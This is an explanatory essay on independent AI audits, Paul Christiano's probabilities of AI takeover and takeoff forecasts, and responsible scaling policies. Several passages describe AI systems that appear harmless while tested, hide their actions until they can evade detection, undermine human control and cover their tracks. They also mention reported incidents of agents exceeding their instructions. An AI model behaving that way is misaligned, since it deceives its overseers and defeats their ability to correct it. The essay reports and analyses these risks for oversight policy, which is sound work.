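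Brundage expects some of the demand for audits to come from private business. A bank that runs important processes on an AI model might want proof that the model has no hidden faults. An insurer covering the bank against interruptions could require an audit, or charge less if the model had passed one. Investors might also insist on audits, especially before a lab sells shares to the public, since shareholders could sue if a neglected risk later caused the price to fall. One of AVERI's donors, the AI Underwriting Company, has a commercial interest in the plan's success because it is an insurer that writes AI standards and would use audits to check compliance with them.

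Brundage and his colleagues do not think the market will be enough to get AI companies audited. Some insurers have excluded AI from their policies, and some developers have few business customers to put pressure on them. The paper's example of such a developer is Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. Brundage and his colleagues want governments to require audits when buying AI for health care and defence. They also discuss a general legal duty, but do not settle its terms.

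Events in 2026 only partly supported the market theory. Anthropic gave auditors access after a public promise by its chief executive and a White House accord, during a series of incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions. It was also preparing to sell shares, and IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reported that its presentation to investors emphasized safety. Investors may therefore have contributed to this decision, but these accounts do not mention insurers or business customers.

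### What exists so far

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, so METR could examine systems that customers might never see. METR also stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

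In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an arrangement that goes further. Six METR staff now have company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic does not pay it. Brundage and his coauthors had suggested embedding auditors as a simple way to monitor a company continuously, and at AAL-3 they require auditors' funding to come from a source other than the company being audited.

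Anthropic's redaction rights match the plan less closely. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require METR to remove material in narrow categories set beforehand, including customer data, legally privileged documents and details of model architecture. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. That right is useful, but the paper proposes a stronger check. It also allows redactions, but the full report would go to the company's board, and sometimes to a regulator, and disputes would go to an arbitrator who could overrule the company.

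METR's access is also narrower than AAL-3, which gives auditors authority to examine any system, process or decision. The arrangement looks most like AAL-2 with a few features of AAL-3. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The auditing paper has coauthors who work at the first three. The assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

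The plan allows for several specialist auditors, provided that a lead auditor combines their findings and answers for the whole audit. Auditors should also be free to widen an inquiry when they find something, because a narrow scope lets a company keep a promise in form but not in substance. Their right to request delays may matter more than it seems, since an audit of a fast-changing system can become misleading within days or weeks, and a late warning may describe a product that has already changed.

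The Illinois law SB 315, signed in July 2026, makes previously voluntary audits mandatory. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit alone would leave long gaps between checks. Brundage and his coauthors suggest reviewing slow-changing areas, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. They also want automatic monitoring of filters and model behaviour, and extra reviews after major releases and incidents.

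### Objections and the paper's answers

Auditors who depend on a company may be too lenient with it. Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron before its collapse, earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. To limit such conflicts of interest, the paper proposes banning lead auditors from directly owning shares in the companies they audit, separating audits from consulting, and imposing waiting periods on people moving between labs and audit firms. It also suggests that insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay the auditors, but recommends none of these yet because there is little evidence about which works best. It does cite one encouraging experiment, in which Esther Duflo and colleagues found that pollution auditors in India reported more truthfully when they no longer depended on the factories for their appointment and pay.

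METR refuses industry money, but it could still be influenced in other ways. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff and would have no power that Anthropic could not take back. Part of the evidence is METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts lab staff.

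Brundage and his coauthors concede that assessors may soften their findings to keep their access. They see mandatory audits and standard contracts as protection against this. A legal requirement would stop companies from going without an auditor, but companies that can choose their auditors may still avoid strict ones. Anthropic compares METR to bank examiners, but bank examiners have legal authority. Brundage and his coauthors would still leave most auditing to private bodies, because they do not want one institution to hold all the power over AI oversight and because governments struggle to hire enough specialists. Governments would set the basic rules and punish bad auditors.

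Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest labs. IT之家 reported that Anthropic was expected to be valued at more than $2 trillion at its share sale, so several million dollars a year for audits would be trivial. But a small developer might abandon a product because it could not afford even AAL-1. Brundage and his co-authors would match the audit level to the risk and automate what they can, though they expect some of the savings to go into more thorough tests. Companies may worry more about exposing their secrets, so they propose vetting staff, using company-owned devices and dividing sensitive material among auditors.

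The lack of agreed standards is harder to deal with. Strict rules encourage box-ticking, but if the rules are loose, companies can choose auditors who will go easy on them. The AI Evaluator Forum, which AVERI helped to found, has a first standard covering matters such as access, conflicts of interest and the right to publish. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more demanding "gold standard". The paper also proposes an official body to inspect auditors and withdraw their credentials, modelled on the board the United States created after the Enron scandal. Until that body exists, auditors can measure a company against its own policies, the law and good practice elsewhere. That is a reasonable stopgap, but a company with weak policies would have an easier audit.

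Outside auditors are also in short supply. In January 2026 the authors estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. They put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50, so the six people now at Anthropic would have been about 12% to 29% of the organisation. METR has since also taken on work at OpenAI. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that access is of limited use without expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

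Brundage proposes mixed audit teams from accounting firms, security testers, AI safety nonprofits and universities. He and his co-authors also propose formal accreditation and extra training for academics, including graduate students. They want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, because a small organisation could be ruined if a lab sued it over a report that hurt the lab's share price. They want that protection to be narrow, so that either the developer or the auditor remains liable when an audited system causes harm.

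## Paul Christiano's catastrophe probabilities and takeoff forecasts

Brundage argued that time was short but did not estimate the chance of disaster. Paul Christiano has published many such estimates, and the outcome of one of his forecasts is already known. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he did foundational work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly.

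### The figures in "My views on 'doom'"

In late April 2023 Christiano spoke on the technology podcast Bankless of a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. He also gave a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which most humans die. Fortune (2023) quoted both figures. He wrote a short post, "My views on 'doom'", largely because some people had misread them. In it he gave three main probabilities and broke each into parts. In the post, "powerful AI" means AI that can make human labour obsolete, and "most humans" means more than half.

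- **AI takeover: 22%.** AI systems govern the world, and people have failed to build ones that share their values or care much about helping them. He gave 15% to a takeover by systems that humans build, and 7% to a later takeover by smarter AI that those systems build.
- **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI: 20%.** He gave 11% to deaths from an AI takeover and 9% to deaths from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism.
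- **Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI: 46%.** This includes the 22% for takeover and the 9% for mass death without one. The other 15% covers things like a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments, or people driving themselves crazy.

These events overlap. His figures imply five outcomes that exclude one another:

| Outcome | Probability | AI takeover? | Most humans die? | Future irreversibly damaged? |
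|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, most humans die | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover, most humans survive | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| No takeover, most humans die | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neither, but lasting damage | 15% | No | No | Yes |
| None of these | 54% | No | No | No |
| **Total for each event** | **100%** | **22%** | **20%** | **46%** |

The table counts every takeover as happening within the ten years. Christiano told a reader that almost all of the probability fell in that period, though his post hadn't distinguished those takeovers from later ones. People who survived the first decade of a takeover might still die later, so the second row does not imply long-term survival.

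People who discuss AI risk often ask each other for a "p(doom)", a single probability of catastrophe. Christiano's could be 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on what the person asking means by doom. His figures for takeover and mass death sum to 42%, but the chance of at least one of them is 31%, because the sum counts the 11% chance of both twice. More than half of the 46% involves no takeover. One reader, whose own figure was 80 to 90%, had assumed that Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%, and found that they disagreed less than he had thought.

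The estimates also assume that people will try to prevent a catastrophe. Christiano put the chance that human-built systems take over at 15% in the post, but at about 50% if no one made an effort to avoid it. If that neglect continued indefinitely, he thought an eventual takeover might be 80 to 90% likely. He admitted that "no effort" is hard to define, since a company that wants its product to work will do some safety research anyway. But the gap between 50% and 15% suggests he thought ordinary precautions could remove most of this risk.

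Another reader thought disaster at least 95% likely unless governments and companies responded effectively. Christiano replied that he had "very little idea" how real a problem takeover would be. He didn't know whether models would learn to deceive the people training them, or whether a model trained to answer easy questions honestly would stay honest on hard ones. He had little sympathy for anyone confident in either direction.

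### Losing control gradually

Christiano thinks that if AI takes over, there is a 50% chance that most people survive. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described how this might happen. He expected two slower problems, which he called going out "with a whimper" and "with a bang", rather than the stereotypical catastrophe in which a malicious machine surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

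The whimper scenario arises because machine learning makes it far easier to reach goals that people can measure soon, and does much less for other goals. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but there is no quick result to learn from if they want to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints may hide its failures and suppress the complaints. Companies that use it to raise profits may manipulate their customers and capture their regulators.

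For a while people notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to correct by their own reasoning, so they automate the corrections too, again using goals that are easy to measure. Christiano thought people might never all agree that something had gone wrong. They really would be getting richer for a time, and a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

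Christiano's "bang" scenario arises from how training selects AI systems. Training searches through a huge number of possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence for its own ends will also score well, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. He worried that it could happen often because a great many goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is very specific. But training changes a system in small steps, and might give it roughly the right goals before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to be a useful strategy.

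Testing may not help much, because if developers give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for a power-seeking system. Such systems would be useful and look harmless until society could no longer recover from many of them failing together. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster might then set off a chain of failures. There could also be no visible disaster, and military leaders might one day give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

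Christiano described mechanisms and did not estimate how likely each was. He conceded that any precise story of a catastrophe is very unlikely to come true in detail. Evidence has begun to appear on the second mechanism. In September 2026 Christiano wrote that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and cover their tracks. He added that recent incidents suggest this is more than theoretical. The first mechanism is much harder to test because, by his account, people would still be arguing about whether it was happening.

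### What "slow takeoff" means

Both stories assume that AI spreads through the economy before it becomes uncontrollable. Christiano had argued for this in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". He predicted a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected a complete eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

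If output doubles in T years at a steady annual growth rate g, then (1 + g)^T = 2, so g = 2^(1/T) − 1. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. For eight and two years, the rates are about 9% and 41%.

At 3% growth, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. Under a slow takeoff, it would grow roughly six times as fast for four years, which the world as a whole has never done, and then speed up further. This is "slow" only compared with a fast takeoff, in which growth jumps from about 3% to thousands of percent without a period at 30%. Christiano pointed out that a slow takeoff means AI changes the world sooner, because weaker systems have large effects before the strongest ones exist.

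Christiano argued that people would have somewhat worse AI before they had extremely powerful AI, because a worse version of something is usually easier to build. The worse AI would be nearly as useful, so it would already have transformed the economy by the time extremely powerful AI arrived. He imagined AI that could produce 50% annual growth arriving before AI that could produce 100%, probably by years. He thought most technologies had developed like this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

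Christiano thought the best argument against a gradual takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains are similar, yet only humans build power stations, so a small improvement in AI might also make an enormous difference. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make each system useful, so he expected AI's usefulness to rise more smoothly. He answered the objection that AGI would rapidly improve itself by arguing that a slightly worse AGI would already have been improving itself, only more slowly.

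Christiano was never certain that takeoff would be gradual. In the later discussions, he gave about a 30% chance of a fast takeoff by his own definition. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander (2022) put Christiano's figure at about one in three and joked that Christiano held the "gradualist torch" only relative to others.

### Yudkowsky's reply, and the trouble with GDP

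Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, went through the essay line by line in an online chat in September 2021. He expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until AI killed everyone. He agreed that there would certainly be earlier and weaker systems, but argued that they need not have proportionate effects. His example was the first nuclear reactor, which was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became fully so, but was of little practical use at that point.

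Yudkowsky's strongest point was that a small gain in an AI's ability could cause a sudden change in its behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would behave well because it would expect to get caught, but it might misbehave once it could hide everything. Until then, the people in charge would have seen only a well-behaved system. This is close to the danger Christiano described in 2019, in which harmful systems act innocently until they no longer need to.

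On chimpanzees, Yudkowsky replied that evolution had produced a small change that made a brain far more general, without selecting for one. Such changes therefore exist, and AI developers might find one too. Christiano's point about usefulness is a reason to expect AI progress to be smoother than evolution's, but it doesn't rule out a jump.

They also disagreed about whether weaker AI could affect the economy much before stronger AI arrived. Yudkowsky noted that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that approval took most of the remaining time. On this view, regulation and habit might hold growth down until an AI appeared that could get around them. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes a related objection without assuming a sudden jump in technology. If the part of the economy driven by AI starts small and grows faster than the rest, total output barely changes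 until that part is large, and by then AI may be close to transforming everything. Gradual technical progress would therefore look abrupt in the national accounts.

Measured output can also understate what AI can do. If AI makes half of a fixed basket of goods ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the other half unchanged, the same money buys about 1.8 times as much. If it makes the first half 10,000 times cheaper, the same money buys just under twice as much. The second AI is far more capable, but the economic figures barely differ. Measured productivity can even fall for a time when firms first adopt a major new technology, while they reorganise around it.

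The data also arrive late, because nobody can confirm a four-year doubling until the four years are over, and statisticians publish and revise their estimates after that. People could lose control of AI before growth speeds up at all. Christiano's criterion is a reasonable way to settle an old argument about the shape of AI progress, but it is close to useless as a warning sign because a government that waited for it would probably act too late.

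Christiano had trouble turning his dispute with Yudkowsky over takeoff into a bet. He suggested that Yudkowsky could win if, for example, output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He admitted this was unsatisfying because Yudkowsky could hardly collect until just before the end of the world.

### The Olympiad forecasts

The two men looked for a disagreement that time would settle sooner, and found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Each year's contest has six problems, worth seven points each. They exchanged forecasts in November 2021, and in February 2022 Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, wrote down the terms:

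- **Gold medal.** Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the time limits of a public challenge called the IMO Grand Challenge. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, and Christiano later treated this as exactly 16%.
- **Hardest problem.** Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. This normally meant problem 6. Problem 3 would replace it if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Yudkowsky gave no figure.

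The Grand Challenge also required developers to publish the AI's code before the contest, a condition Yudkowsky left out of his forecast. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano initially used the same deadline and put the probability below 4%, then doubled that figure after looking at past problems and medal cut-offs. But in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, he asked for it to depend on an AI built before the contest.

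In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold. According to the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

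Yudkowsky won on gold, although he too had thought an AI gold medal unlikely. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1, so lower is better. Christiano scores (1 − 0.08)² ≈ 0.85 and Yudkowsky (1 − 0.16)² ≈ 0.71. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Under a different measure, which Christiano had agreed to in advance, Yudkowsky earns one "bit" of credit for giving the event twice the probability Christiano did. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit.

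Christiano's forecast was more accurate for the hardest problem, which he gave an AI a 4% chance of solving. In 2025, OpenAI's model solved the first five problems but failed the sixth, a combinatorics problem that his rule selects as the hardest. In 2024, a Google DeepMind system solved problem 6 but missed problem 3, which his rule selects for that year because problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. No AI solved the selected problem in either contest. Christiano correctly expected the hardest problems to take AI longer, but he underestimated how much it could achieve without solving them.

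Some onlookers made better forecasts than both men. Soon after Christiano posted the terms, one person bet the probability on a play-money market down from 58% to 40%, and thought even that was too high. Another reader, who had served on the jury of a harder contest, explained that a gold medal was much more likely than a solution to the hardest problem, because software could already solve most geometry problems and in some years several other problems would suit a machine.

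Events with an 8% chance happen about one time in twelve, so one miss does not show that Christiano forecasts badly. He also thought the bet was weak evidence about his deeper disagreement with Yudkowsky, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. But he had written beforehand that if an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He added that he would raise them somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems. That is what happened, so by his own rule he should have raised his probability of a hard takeoff, but to less than 50%.

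The catastrophe figures are harder to score. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 20% likely happen about a fifth of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts with known results, and there is no such record for AI takeovers. Christiano did not claim to be well calibrated. He told readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He advised people not to defer to his figures, even the 15% for a takeover by human-built systems, which was the only one closely related to his job.

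A spread that wide makes the difference between his 20% and his 22% meaningless. Agreement with other people's estimates doesn't add much either. One commenter reached 24% for takeover by a cruder method and thought the similarity mostly showed how uninformative such numbers are. The figures still distinguish Christiano from someone who puts the risk of takeover at 1% and from someone who thinks it is nearly certain. To give them, he also had to say which events he meant, which is probably the most valuable part of the post.

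### The forecasts in 2026

World output has not come close to doubling in four years, let alone in one, so Christiano's takeoff forecast is still unresolved. He now expects much more abrupt progress in AI than he once did. In his September 2026 statement on joining OpenAI's board, he wrote that AI might soon do all the work of AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months. Christiano's own estimate ranged from several months to several years.

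Once AI can do all of this work, better training methods produce more and better AI researchers, who then find still better methods. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and experiments need scarce computing power. Christiano thought the feedback might be strong enough to overcome both obstacles. In that case, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nine years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017. That is at least 18 times the average pace of those years. He believed the result would be superintelligence.

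He called the existing evidence for this loop very uncertain. OpenAI's prediction is a forecast about its own products and does not measure how much research they do now. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano pointed in November to hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. These results are strong evidence that AI can do original technical work. They show less about how fast AI research would go, because a proof needs little besides thought, while a new training method needs expensive experiments.

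In the same November interview, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. That is hard to reconcile with a slow takeoff by his 2018 definition. If the world economy grew by 3% a year for three years, it would have to grow by 83% in the fourth to complete a four-year doubling. If superintelligence came within a year and soon made output double annually, weaker AI would have almost no time to produce growth like that first. The forecast could be consistent with a slow takeoff if superintelligence took years to affect the economy, but then economic growth would be a poor measure of how fast AI was advancing, as his critics had argued.

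His estimates of the danger now come with dates:

| When he gave it | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI systems built by humans take over | No fixed date | 15% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Next year | 4% |
| September 2026 | The same | Next three years | 15% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | Next year | "More like" 10% than 1% |

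Christiano's 15% estimate from 2023 covered the whole period until human thinking is basically obsolete as labour. By September 2026 he gave the same figure for three years alone. He worded the two estimates differently, but the events they describe are similar enough to show that he had become much more worried about the near future.

The rise from 4% to 10% between September and November is less clear. Christiano said the risk looked more like 10% than 1%, which is looser than the headline "about 10%". In terms of ratios, 4% is closer to 10% than to 1%, so he could have said the same in September. He did say the risk would be "significantly more than" 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. He wanted them to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect the algorithms from theft, which he thought would take at least months and possibly six to twelve. He stressed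 that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

The one-year estimates run until the autumn of 2027. If there has been no takeover by then, that will be only weak evidence that they were too high, because a 10% forecast implies a 90% chance of no takeover.

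## Paul Christiano on responsible scaling policies

By late 2026, Christiano wanted AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft. Three years earlier, he had proposed a more general rule of this kind, the responsible scaling policy (RSP). Under an RSP, a company decides in advance which abilities its current safeguards could not contain, tests new models for those abilities, and stops if they appear before better safeguards are ready.

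The idea came from ARC Evals, a team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center that later became the independent organisation METR. Anthropic published the first RSP on 19 September 2023, and ARC Evals set out the general design a week later. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits Christiano with much of the content and design. That autumn, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* described him as leading the push for labs to adopt RSPs.

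### How an RSP works

A good policy, in METR's view, has five parts:

- the test results that would show it is, or might well be, unsafe to go further;
- the safeguards the company needs in order to contain dangerous abilities;
- a testing procedure that catches early signs of those abilities;
- a readiness to pause development if the safeguards are not there in time;
- ways for outsiders to check that the company is keeping its word and not rewriting the policy in a hurry.

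Suppose a company worries that a model could guide would-be terrorists through building a biological weapon, so it tests for that ability. If the model has it, the company needs to make sure that nobody, including its own staff, can get such help from the model, and that nobody can steal the weights. If it can't prevent such misuse, it may not use the model at all, even internally. If it can't prevent theft, it must secure the weights as well as it can and build no more models with that ability until its security improves. If it can prevent both, it can carry on, and can sell the same model for medical research.

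No adequate safeguards exist for some abilities. METR thought that it might take major scientific advances to contain an AI that could set off very rapid progress by automating AI research. In that case, METR thought, a policy might have to commit the company to an indefinite pause.

METR hoped that people who feared AI and people who thought it was too early to worry could support the same policy, because each side would expect the tests to prove it right. The plan works only if the tests are good, and METR warned that the science behind them was very new.

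METR also allowed an exception for a developer that thought its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. Such a developer might in some scenarios continue past its own limits, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that what it was doing was no longer safe.

### Christiano's case

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023), Christiano wrote that developers lacked the scientific understanding to deploy superhuman AI without considerable risk, and the security even to train it safely. He thought that if safeguards never improved, the only question would be when to stop. He considered the risk at the time low enough that a company could defend continuing if it had a good plan for noticing and responding to danger. He preferred a published plan to a vague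 promise to be safe because outsiders could debate whether the plan was adequate.

Christiano estimated that a very good RSP, implemented well, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. He expected clear signs of dangerous abilities to appear before a catastrophe, and thought realistic requirements would then lead developers to either manage the danger or pause.

Christiano's tenfold estimate was for something close to a worldwide system of enforced standards, so it gives little idea of what one company's voluntary policy could achieve. In the discussion under *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* on the Alignment Forum, a reader called the figure "wild", since even perfect tests would probably lead to a pause of only a few years. Christiano answered that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development", and that a very good policy would force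 a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely hard. He guessed that, with a good enough understanding of the risk, there was perhaps a 50% chance of holding off for many years. The reader then raised their own estimate of the reduction from about 1.15 times to about 1.25.

Christiano told another reader that RSPs would not address the 15% chance he gave to humanity ruining its future in other ways, such as a permanent dystopia. Even if RSPs cut the other 31 points of his 46% total tenfold, about 18% would remain, a reduction by a factor of roughly 2.5.

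Christiano did not think RSPs could replace regulation. He thought that some companies would never adopt them, that nobody would adequately oversee those that did, and that the public should demand more safety than developers were likely to provide voluntarily. In his view, a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. But he expected RSPs to make good laws easier to pass, by showing what was practical and getting people used to the idea that serious precautions might be necessary. He said he was no policy expert, and that he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder.

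He also thought a pause could reduce risk more than RSPs if it was global, lasting and well enforced, and if it covered the production of some computing hardware. He thought such a pause was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. The benefits of a pause in the West alone, with chip production continuing, were less clear to him. Development might move to countries with laxer rules, and companies that resumed later would have more chips and could catch up quickly. This unused room for sudden progress is called an "overhang". A critic replied under the essay that the research group AI Impacts had searched for historical examples of a hardware overhang and found none.

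### The critics of 2023

Siméon Campos, who worked on AI safety standards, argued in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* that RSPs skipped the first step of risk management, deciding how much risk is acceptable. American nuclear regulators require reactor designs to keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Anthropic's RSP only called it "unlikely" that a model at a certain level could survive by itself in the real world. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and that if a model did survive, nobody could tell whether the company had been careless or unlucky.

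Campos called METR's exception the "white knight clause" and thought it voided the commitment because every AI company considers itself one of the good ones. He wanted to rename RSPs "Voluntary Safety Commitments". He also doubted the common defence that companies would start with weak policies and strengthen them, and asked for an example of any industry that had done this within five years.

Christiano had already conceded part of this in his essay. He described Anthropic's tests as "extremely rough and preliminary", and he agreed that "responsible" might be the wrong word for companies that still imposed a 1% risk of extinction. But he did not give the numerical limits that Campos wanted.

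Other critics thought RSPs put the burden of proof on the wrong side. *Why do you think RSPs don't put the burden of proof* objected that labs could keep scaling until someone showed a model was dangerous, when they should have to show that scaling was safe. Christiano answered a similar challenge, about dangers nobody has thought of yet, by writing "I don't think you get to move the burden of proof by fiat." He considered such dangers a valid reason for concern, but thought someone still had to persuade governments and developers to act on them. He would personally have voted for stricter limits, but noted that neither he nor Anthropic was the median decision-maker.

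The critic who had disputed the overhang also accused RSPs of supporting "regulatory capture", in which companies would invent their own framework, persuade governments to adopt it and escape anything stricter. Christiano had written in the essay that he advocated RSPs where the likely alternative seemed to be less action, and that openness about them would give outsiders a focus for debate and for pushing for improvements.

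Some of the leading advocates had personal ties to the companies. An Anthropic employee wrote *RSPs are pauses done right*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR with framing and language, disclosed in *We're not ready* that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

### What became of the promise to stop

The policies spread almost as fast as METR had hoped. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Christiano had written that he worried mainly about whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out, and Anthropic's record shows why. He had praised four features of its first RSP, which sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Readers can follow each feature through the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling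 Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| What Christiano praised in 2023 | What happened to it by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Specific test results that would trigger ASL-3 safeguards | In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the danger threshold |
| A stated goal for protecting model weights at ASL-3 | Anthropic kept ASL-3 protections, but in May 2025 excluded theft by sophisticated insiders |
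| A promise to define ASL-4 and its tests before going beyond ASL-3 | Anthropic dropped it in March 2025 |
| Early guidance on ASL-4, including security against determined states | Similar measures are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone |

Some of these changes are defensible. Fixed tests go out of date quickly. Requiring a company to argue that its model is safe also puts more of the burden of proof on the company, as the critics wanted in 2023, though a weak argument is harder to spot than a failed test.

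The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the first RSP as saying that its system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. Anthropic now argues that if one developer stops while careless rivals continue, the rivals set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

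Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases, both involving a "highly capable" model. This roughly means a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at up to five times the cost, or one that doubles the rate of AI progress, fitting two years' progress into one. If AI would normally improve ninefold in a year, it would have to improve 81-fold (9 × 9) instead.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. If even one close rival is careless, which is when the old promise would have hurt Anthropic most, the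 company has promised only to "strongly consider" a pause.

Campos suggested in 2023 that labs pledge to adopt strict safeguards if all their large competitors did the same. Anthropic's second case is close to that pledge, though Campos wanted governments to reliably enforce the agreement.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the rewrite, acknowledged that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him exactly that more than a dozen times and said he should hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi wrote that many close observers considered the commitments broken and that some no longer trusted any lab's promises about safety. An RSP is useful mainly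 because other people can rely on it, so the loss of trust matters even if Anthropic's reasoning about its rivals is correct.

OpenAI had moved in the same direction earlier. Its 2023 framework barred further development of any model that still posed a "critical" risk after safeguards. The April 2025 revision still required OpenAI to halt development at the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. But the revision also allowed the company to lower its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI said so publicly, did not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stayed more careful than the rival. Google DeepMind's first framework contained no firm promise to stop, since the company could either pause work or add further protocols. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that its adoption of the measures might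 depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

### Outside review and the state laws

In place of the promise to pause, Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the first report, from February, and did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological filters, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A written policy could not prevent that failure, but outsiders might not have learned of it without the reporting requirement.

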